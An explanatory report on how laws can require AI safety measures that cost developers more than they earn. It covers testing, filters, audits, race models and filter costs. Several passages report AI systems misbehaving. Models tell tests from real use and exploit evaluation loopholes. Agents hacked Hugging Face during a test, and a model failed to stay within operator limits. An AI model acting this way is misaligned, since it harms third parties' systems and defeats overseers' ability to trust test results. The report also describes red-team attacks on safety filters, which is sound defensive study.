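# Regulatory design for safety requirements that impose costs without revenue

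## What these requirements are and the ideas needed to judge them

An **unrewarded safety measure** is a precaution that adds cost for a developer without a matching gain in sales or price. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual examples are tests for dangerous abilities, filters against misuse, model security, outside audits and delayed releases. Most of the benefit goes to people who are not the developer's customers, which is the main argument for requiring such measures by law. The requirements apply mainly to **frontier developers**, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, program computers and answer questions across many fields. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers.

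The word "matching" matters in that definition because almost every precaution brings a developer some return, but some bring in much less than they cost.

### Five measures and who gains from them

Pre-release testing takes place before **deployment**, when a developer makes a model available to outside users. Staff or hired specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen. The developer pays for the specialists and computing power, and the work takes weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Those safeguards protect the potential victims of an attack, most of whom will never have bought anything from the company.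 The report also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer can pay for testing that fails to detect a dangerous ability.

A misuse filter refuses a request, or blocks an output, that is likely to serve a harmful purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union (EU) has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that the ban covers a general-purpose image tool when such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, such as output filtering. The capability alone does not trigger the ban. The filter protects the person in the picture, who has no part in the sale, but makes the product worse for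 the user who asked for the picture. The developer therefore pays for the filter and also loses some business, including from people whose harmless requests it wrongly refuses.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them, and has the computers to run them, can use the model without the developer's filters. Protecting them takes access controls, guarded hardware and checks on staff, all at the developer's expense. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could require the companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. This is a commentator's suspicion, and the theft has not been established. Developers have a strong motive to protect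 their weights, which are among their most valuable property. But that motive covers only their own losses, and a thief who used the model to attack a power grid would do most of the damage to others.

In an independent audit, an outside examiner checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules. The developer pays the fee and gives up staff time. Regulators and the public get the assurance, though a bank or hospital that buys AI services may also want it and pay a little more for it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent the conflicts of interest that can arise when companies select and pay their own auditors.

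Delayed release is probably the most expensive of the five for a company in a close race. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months gives up three months of revenue from it, and a rival may use the time to take its customers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a warning from Brussels that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without sufficient safety testing. Delay benefits people whom the model might have harmed in its unfinished state, and those who use the interval to repair weak computer systems. It also makes would-be users wait for whatever good the model would have done them. Delay does not prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company, whether on test or in **internal deployment**, the use of a model by its own developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked the AI company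 Hugging Face during a test, so a later release date would not have stopped them.

### What customers pay for

The distinction between customers and strangers matters in all five cases. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) notes that a dissatisfied user can move to a competitor, demand compensation or give up the product. This gives a developer reason to reduce wrong answers, which customers notice and resent, though Weil concedes that the pressure is imperfect because some harms are hard to detect and switching can be costly. Someone whose clinic loses its records to another person's AI-assisted cyberattack can't apply this pressure, because they never bought the model and so can't threaten to stop buying it.

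Many safety measures benefit both customers and other people. A test for hacking ability will also turn up ordinary defects, and a filter that blocks fraud spares a corporate customer some embarrassment about its own employees. Policy should therefore consider how much of a measure's cost customers will cover and how much of its benefit goes to other people. It would be a mistake to classify each precaution as either commercial or charitable and regulate only the charitable ones.

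An invented case with fixed numbers makes this easier to handle. Suppose that a measure, the **example measure**, costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm to third parties from 0.2% to 0.1%. Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size:

- without the measure, 0.2% × $100 billion = $200 million a year;
- with the measure, 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

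The measure thus costs $50 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. Customers value it enough to bring the developer only $5 million a year, a tenth of the cost. Suppose also that the developer has $20 billion in assets that a court could reach, and a 50% chance of having to pay if the harm occurs. Nobody has estimated these figures for a real measure. They are for comparing instruments under the same assumptions.

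### Terms from law and economics

Economists would call the $100 billion harm an **externality**, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. For example, a steel mill that pollutes a river can sell its steel at a price that leaves out the losses of fishermen downstream. The usual result is **underinvestment**, meaning the company stops spending on safety before the point where one more dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm to everyone. A government that requires spending beyond that point wastes money, because each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm.

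A government can step in before or after harm occurs. An **ex ante rule** is a requirement that applies before any harm has occurred. For example, a drug company must get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new prescription medicine. **Ex post liability** is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, as when a driver who hits a pedestrian while texting owes the pedestrian damages. Liability does not fully deter defendants who are **judgment-proof**, meaning that they cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause. An uninsured driver with no savings can lose a lawsuit over a crash and pay the victim next to nothing. A large company can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. The developer in the example has $20 billion, so it could pay at most a fifth of a $100 billion loss.

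A **mandate** is a legal duty to take a measure or reach a result, backed by a penalty. Carmakers, for instance, must fit seat belts in new cars or face fines. A **safe harbor** instead rewards a company that meets a stated standard with legal protection. Under American copyright law, a website can avoid damages for what its users upload if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

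### The instruments

The most direct instrument is a duty, where the legislature states what a developer must do or what result it must reach, and an agency checks. A duty needs a penalty, and whether a company takes the duty seriously depends largely on the penalty's size relative to the cost of compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

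Liability lets the developer choose its precautions and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. Weil prefers it to detailed rules for two main reasons. First, legislators don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, and they plainly don't agree. Second, a company that must pay for whatever goes wrong has reason to look for precautions that no regulator thought of, while a company under a detailed rule has little reason to do more than the rule requires. The argument is good to the extent that the developer can pay, but developers can't pay for the largest harms, which are the ones frontier safety law mostly addresses.

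Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. The law requires developers to hold insurance, as most countries require drivers to, so that victims can be compensated up to the policy's limit. The developer pays a premium every year, whether or not anything happens. Insurers can also encourage care by charging careful companies less, but they may not be able to tell which companies are careful when the risk is an AI catastrophe that has never occurred.

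A subsidy moves the cost to the taxpayer. The government might pay for testing or lend the computing power to run it. The main worry is low **additionality**, where additionality is the share of subsidized safety work that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a company already planned to run certain tests, a grant for them changes who pays but does not improve safety.

A single statute can combine these instruments by imposing a duty to test, a fine for neglecting it and a safe harbor from lawsuits for developers that pass an audit. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports, and others that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

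### The law in December 2026

Most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary at the start of 2026, as Bengio and colleagues noted, but the EU and some US states now have binding laws. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025 and have been subject to fines since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The postponement of the AI Act applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment, not to these duties. Models that may pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, carry additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests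 for information*. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Congress has enacted nothing comparable, and the White House favors voluntary safeguards. The bill furthest along in public debate is the FRONTIER Act, which two representatives, one from each party, introduced on 23 July. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same day, three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, not yet introduced, as the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced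 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 Senate seats by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 Senate votes. Two of the three speakers at the 1 December panel that Keith covered doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

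### The order of decisions

Governments make these choices with little evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies verify the claims, and later policy can draw on the findings.

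The dilemma is easier to manage when a government takes the questions in order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Would developers pay for the measure anyway? If they would, a mandate adds paperwork and little safety.
2. What does the measure cost, and how much of it is worth having?
3. Must the rule apply before deployment, or is it enough to act once harm has occurred?
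4. When should the rule begin to bind? The **lead time**, the period between the adoption of a rule and the date on which it binds, lets developers prepare and leaves the public unprotected in the meantime.
5. What exactly must a developer do, and which developers must do it?
6. How will anyone know whether a developer has complied, and what does it cost the developer if it has not?
7. What can liability and insurance do that a mandate cannot?
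8. Should public money, or some other reward, cover part of the bill?

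## Finding out whether developers would pay for the measure anyway

A government considering a safety requirement can estimate how much the measure would benefit the developer and how much it would benefit everyone, including the developer, then compare each figure with the cost. If the developer would earn or save more than the measure costs, it will probably adopt the measure without a rule. If the total benefit to everyone is less than the cost, nobody should adopt it. A rule is worth considering when the measure would lose the developer money but its total benefit exceeds its cost.

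### The two accounts

The example measure is such a case. For $50 million a year it prevents $100 million of expected harm, so society comes out $50 million ahead, before counting anything that customers gain. The developer's account looks different:

- In expected damages, the developer saves 0.001 (the cut in the yearly chance of the harm) × 50% (its chance of having to pay) × $20 billion (the most it can pay) = $10 million a year.
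- Customers bring in another $5 million a year.

The measure is therefore worth $15 million a year to the developer and costs $50 million. A developer that cares only about profit will decline it. To change that decision, a fine, a subsidy or the fear of bad publicity would have to be worth at least $35 million a year.

A government will rarely have such figures for a real measure, but it can still ask why the developer's gain would be small and look at what developers have done when no law compelled them.

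### Why the developer gains so little

The gap exists because the harm falls on third parties. If nobody could sue, the developer would save nothing by preventing the harm and would gain only the $5 million from customers. Lawsuits make the developer pay for some of the harm, but in the example it pays for only $10 million of the $100 million.

Limited assets explain most of that loss. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, so harm on the scale of $100 billion has happened before. A developer that could pay for the full harm, and had the same 50% chance of having to pay, would save $50 million a year. With the $5 million from customers, it would adopt the measure.

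Harm that is hard to trace explains the rest. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attacker used, and a court may struggle to decide whether the fault lay with the model or with the company that built a product on it. The 50% in the example represents this doubt. Even if a developer with only $20 billion were certain to pay, it would gain $25 million a year from the measure, which is half the cost.

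Another weakness of some safety work is that the company that pays for it can't keep the benefit. Friedman's example is software that detects and restrains dangerous behavior in AI systems. One company's use of the software doesn't limit anyone else's, and competitors can copy it once it is released, so the inventor has trouble charging for it. Arbel (2026) describes a related difficulty in *Catalytic Regulation*. If a safety technique does give its owner a market advantage, the owner has reason to keep it secret, and other companies' models stay as dangerous as they were.

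Preparation for emergencies is especially hard to fund. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what to do when prevention fails. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, the effects of a cyberattack spread until they compromise safety procedures in biological laboratories. To respond well, the developer, the cloud provider, the laboratories and a government agency would need to have agreed beforehand who does what. Such an agreement benefits all of them and the public, but each company that prepares has to pay for planning and constant monitoring and may have to slow its own development, so each has reason to wait for the others to go first.

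Mengesha also argues that companies have a reason not to announce exactly what would make them stop, because doing so gives up some of their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modeled on climate change, players had to contribute jointly to avert a disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay, even among players who understood the stakes. Mengesha relies more on comparisons with these experiments, nuclear safety and pandemics than on figures for what AI companies spend.

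The example leaves out competition, which can add to a developer's costs. Suppose the measure also delayed new models, and the developer lost $20 million a year in profit to a faster competitor. Its shortfall would rise from $35 million to $55 million. The net result for society would hardly change, because most of what one company loses the other gains. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realized they were coming whether or not he took part, and then decided to take part at full speed.

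### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how far rivalry alone can push safety down. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

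A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose that all n teams have chosen the same level of safety, and one of them considers cutting its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and if it does win it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at:

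s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, s = 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

Knowing about capabilities usually makes this race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, and it stays there if they also learn each other's. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skimping on safety is a good way to win, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

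The results depend on strong assumptions. The race has one prize and one winner, the teams choose once and can't respond to each other, and precautions always slow a team down and never attract a customer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. This makes the result more striking, because the teams skimp on safety even though a disaster would hurt them too. Rivalry can therefore cause underinvestment even without limited assets or weak courts. Nobody knows how much it causes among real developers, because nobody can observe μ or e.

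Later models let companies watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each stop development for good. If the danger is small compared with the profit from continuing, each company continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each prefers to stop if the other does too. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. When each takes long enough to find out, both can also end up continuing until disaster strikes, since neither would do better by stopping alone.

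Company leaders have said similar things. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that companies can slow down and speed up again, and that the danger grows as the best model gets further ahead of safety research. Companies restrain themselves without any government when the danger is high and race constantly when it is low. In between, either can happen. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide the abilities of models they have not yet released. Information about a rival can therefore feed a race if it shows that the rival is close behind, or help end one if it shows that the rival has stopped.

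A regulator should take limited comfort from this. The companies in these models hold back because a disaster would end the profits of both. A $100 billion harm to strangers might bankrupt one developer and leave its rival in business, which gives the industry much less reason for restraint. Even the threat of a disaster that hits every company may not restrain them. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies release their systems early however large the common catastrophe would be, because a company that waits gains little safety if its rival goes ahead anyway.

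### Safety that business customers pay for

The race models have no customers, but Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a model around them to explain how a market can pay for some safety on its own. One provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies that use the model in a chatbot. The chatbot saves money but occasionally gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting data and training the model further, but an agency's training helps only that agency, while the provider's helps them all.

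The decisions come in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each business separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add.
4. The businesses compete, each choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy works backward from the last step, because everyone anticipates what will come later. A business's cost for each unit it sells is:

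a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is how much safety training the provider does, and k is how much the business adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of the provider's training, because that training fits the business's needs less closely than the business's own. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The term b is the cost of accidents that more training can prevent, and a is the cost that no amount of training can prevent.

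Each business has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and adds whatever part of it the provider has not supplied. If the provider has already met the target, the business adds nothing. The target rises when accidents cost more and falls when training data costs more.

Businesses invest in safety partly to take sales from each other. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but the sales it takes from rivals are not a gain for the industry as a whole. With five businesses whose products score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that a business gains about 2.3 times as much from a cut in its own costs as the whole industry does. Businesses therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. However, competition also reduces profits, and in the model each additional competitor lowers the businesses' safety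 target.

The provider has a weaker incentive. It pays for its training before it bargains over fees, and the fees return only part of the benefit, depending on its bargaining power. Suppose it captures half of the benefit through subscription fees and ρ is 0.5. As long as the businesses still do some training of their own, the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximize industry profit. The businesses would be willing to pay jointly for more, but each bargains alone, so the provider doesn't receive that money. Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because competition between the businesses over safety increases its incentive. Each business values safety at more than its worth to the industry, and the provider receives some of that value through fees.

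Tsoy then considers minimum safety standards that a regulator could set. A standard for the businesses' finished products changes nothing if they already meet it. If the standard is stricter than their target, they do more, and the provider does at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's model never lowers total safety but may not raise it. While the provider's contribution stays below the businesses' target, they cut their own training to offset any increase, and the total stays the same. The rule then shifts work to the provider, which can do it once for everybody, and this may save money without making the products safer.

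Fines for accidents increase b, and so increase investment. Subsidies make training cheaper, but they increase total training only if the government pays the businesses while they still do some of their own, and the provider once they have stopped. Standards and fines reduce profits, so harsh ones may lead businesses to give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid this at the taxpayer's expense. If the law shifts part of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, safety stays the same, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees.

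Using an earlier model, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak safety regulation can backfire and reduce investment. Tsoy, who adds competition and bargaining over fees, does not find this effect.

The model covers only part of the problem that frontier safety laws address. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes and studies smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. Tsoy also assumes that audits work, that fines are large enough that nobody cheats, that all businesses are alike, and that AI does not drive any of them out of the market.

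The model's omission of catastrophes matters most here. In Tsoy's market, every accident costs some business money, so that business has a reason to pay to prevent it. In the example measure, customers contribute $5 million a year, but the people who would receive the $100 million benefit buy nothing from anyone in the chain. The model therefore gives a government some reason to rely on ordinary fines and market pressure for a chatbot's bad advice, but none to rely on them for an attack on a power grid.

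### What developers have done

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha notes a related provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches the same level of capability without them. Both conditions depend on rivals, as we would expect from the race models. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Arbel, the team received 1% to 2%.

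Arbel also looks to the car industry. In 1956 Ford built an advertising campaign around safety. It promoted stronger door locks, padded dashboards and seat belts, which were a $9 option according to the Henry Ford museum's *"New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design," 1956*. Sales did not rise, and many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to the same museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the executive behind the campaign, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

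*1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, finds little evidence that the campaign was the commercial disaster later writers described. Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet. Volvo did better. It made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, let its competitors use the design, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

Ford and Volvo were both selling a device that protects the person who buys it, so Volvo's success doesn't show that an AI developer would gain sales by protecting strangers. If Ford won no extra sales by protecting its own customers, the developer has even less reason to expect them.

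In the summer of 2026, however, AI developers did pay for safety by delaying training and canceling a release, which is expensive in a close race. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within the limits its operators had set, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

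One explanation is that reputation and the fear of regulation are enough to make developers careful. Another is that developers pay only after something has gone wrong. The timing of the training pauses favors the second. By the end of July both companies knew that their own AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers, OpenAI's in the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's during badly configured tests. Such an incident changes a developer's financial calculation because customers ask questions, investigators arrive, and legislators start drafting bills. A sum of $35 million is modest compared with the loss of a large contract or the prospect of a hostile law. But the pressure may fade within months, whereas the example measure costs $50 million every year. A pause is also a temporary expense that a company can end at any time.

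The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers act in advance, because OpenAI acted on test results for a model it had not released. Two facts weaken this evidence. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that goes beyond its instructions endangers the customer who uses it. Fear of regulation was also unusually strong that month. A US senator had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

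Developers' conduct in a quieter year is more useful for distinguishing the two explanations. Bengio and colleagues record that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Such documents are cheap to write. Several companies also added safeguards that year, when tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. These safeguards cost more, and they did not follow a disaster. So developers do sometimes pay in advance, at least when their own tests give a specific warning and the remedy is a filter, which costs much less than a long delay. This evidence is incomplete, however, because companies announce the precautions they take but seldom the ones they decide against.

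### Promises in place of rules

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Other company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

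On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies joined voluntarily, and the accord has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit (*'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, 2026).

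Whether a promise like this can replace a rule depends on why developers are underinvesting. If rivalry is the reason, a joint promise might work, because each developer may be willing to take a precaution once it is confident that the others will. Outside auditors could provide that confidence if the other companies see their findings. Fudenberg and Koh's models partly support this, since restraint is easier to sustain when companies can see what their rivals are doing internally. Even then, the promise covers only the developers who made it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the accord.

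A promise is much less effective when the benefit goes to strangers. In the example, the developer would lose $35 million a year on the measure even if every competitor adopted it. The only incentive an unenforceable promise adds is avoiding the embarrassment of breaking it, which would have to be worth $35 million a year to the developer. Anthropic's change of policy in February and OpenAI's pledge of computing power suggest that companies can often tolerate that embarrassment.

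Mengesha would judge voluntary arrangements less strictly, arguing that without strong institutions it is unreasonable to demand guarantees, and that we should compare an arrangement with having none at all. By that standard the accord could be worth having, particularly if its auditors find problems that the companies missed. Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which companies would record in advance what they will do in particular emergencies. They might deposit a bond and lose it if they fail to act. A large enough bond would change the decision of the developer in the example by adding a penalty for breaking the promise, but a company that already finds the measure unprofitable has little reason to post such a bond voluntarily.

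## Estimating the cost and deciding how much safety to require

A measure that developers would not pay for themselves may still cost more than it is worth. The $50 million price of the example measure is an assumption, but for a real measure a government has to find out the price. The cost takes several forms, which call for different measurements:

- Fixed costs, such as testers' salaries, test suites and auditors' fees, stay much the same however many people use the model. An analyst can count the hours and multiply by pay.
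- Costs per query rise with use. A filter needs computing power for every request it checks, and engineers express this as a percentage of the computing that the model needs without the filter.
- Delay costs the developer the sales that a finished model would have made while it waits. Nobody can observe those sales, so any figure rests on a guess about what would have happened.
- Lost usefulness is the value of the harmless requests that a filter refuses. Developers can count refusals in a sample of real traffic, but the count does not reveal how much each one mattered to the user.

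### What filters cost

Anthropic has published costs for two generations of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, which the company built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote rules on what a model may and may not discuss, and a language model generated example conversations from those rules. The researchers trained two smaller models on the examples, one to check what the user types and another to check the answer as it appears. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the model with filters refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% for the model without them.

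These filters raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness refused far more. The 0.38-point figure is uncertain because *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's own summary of the work, reports that the increase was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, of which 0.38% is only 19.

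A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the cost by checking most conversations very cheaply. A "probe", a simple formula, scores the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. By the researchers' estimate for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter for a closer look. The researchers compared this system with the older design and with two intermediate ones:

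| Design | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, better filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing a model needs without filters, and that it refuses 87% less often than the original filters. The drop in refusals looks smaller in the table, where the older design already refused only 0.073%. The saving in computing did not make the system less safe. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design.

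For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing for the models it must protect, the first filters would cost $237 million a year and their successors about $10 million. A January 2025 estimate of a filter rule's cost would have been more than twenty times too high a year later. A requirement that looks too expensive now may therefore be worth reviewing soon, especially if it relies on new technology.

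These are a company's measurements of its own product, and they leave out the fixed cost of building it. For the first version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked in every case. The filters also cover a narrow subject, and a filter against hacking would probably refuse more harmless requests because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

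Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few users may be wrongly refused much more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so chemists and biologists are probably affected more than people planning a holiday. The total loss depends on both the number of refused requests and the value of each. A service that handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them turns away about 18 million a year. At $1 each, users lose $18 million a year. At $10 each, they lose $180 million, which is more than the expected harm that the example measure prevents.

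### Staff, tests and paperwork

Official estimates mostly cover fixed costs. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of complying with the proposed AI Act at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with perhaps another 2–5% for verification. For a single high-risk application, the Commission expected a company to pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

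The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed instead that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the 17% was an upper bound from that study. The figure did not account for what companies would do anyway. The Center also seemed to apply it to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of applications.

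The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the written procedures by which a company checks its own work. Tech Monitor reported that Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, cited a Commission figure of €193,000 to €330,050 to set up such a system and assess one product, plus €71,400 a year. Commission staff replied that they had left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Both can be right, because a maker of medical devices has had these procedures for years while a startup may have none. A rule costs only what it adds to existing practice, so an estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believes companies already do.

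None of these figures is for frontier models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is closer to the point. It prices the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, using salaries, interviews with experts and costs in other regulated industries. For a model that takes 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, the items were:

- €362,500 for five additional staff to test the model for three months;
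- about €101,000 for outside evaluators;
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model that takes a hundred times as much computing, the total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had an incentive to produce a low estimate, and it described its own arithmetic as "back-of-the-envelope". Parliament's draft also differed from the final law. But even if the true cost for the bigger model were ten times as high, it would still be less than 1% of the investment. Paperwork and routine testing take a much larger share of small developers' budgets, because fixed costs do not shrink with the budget.

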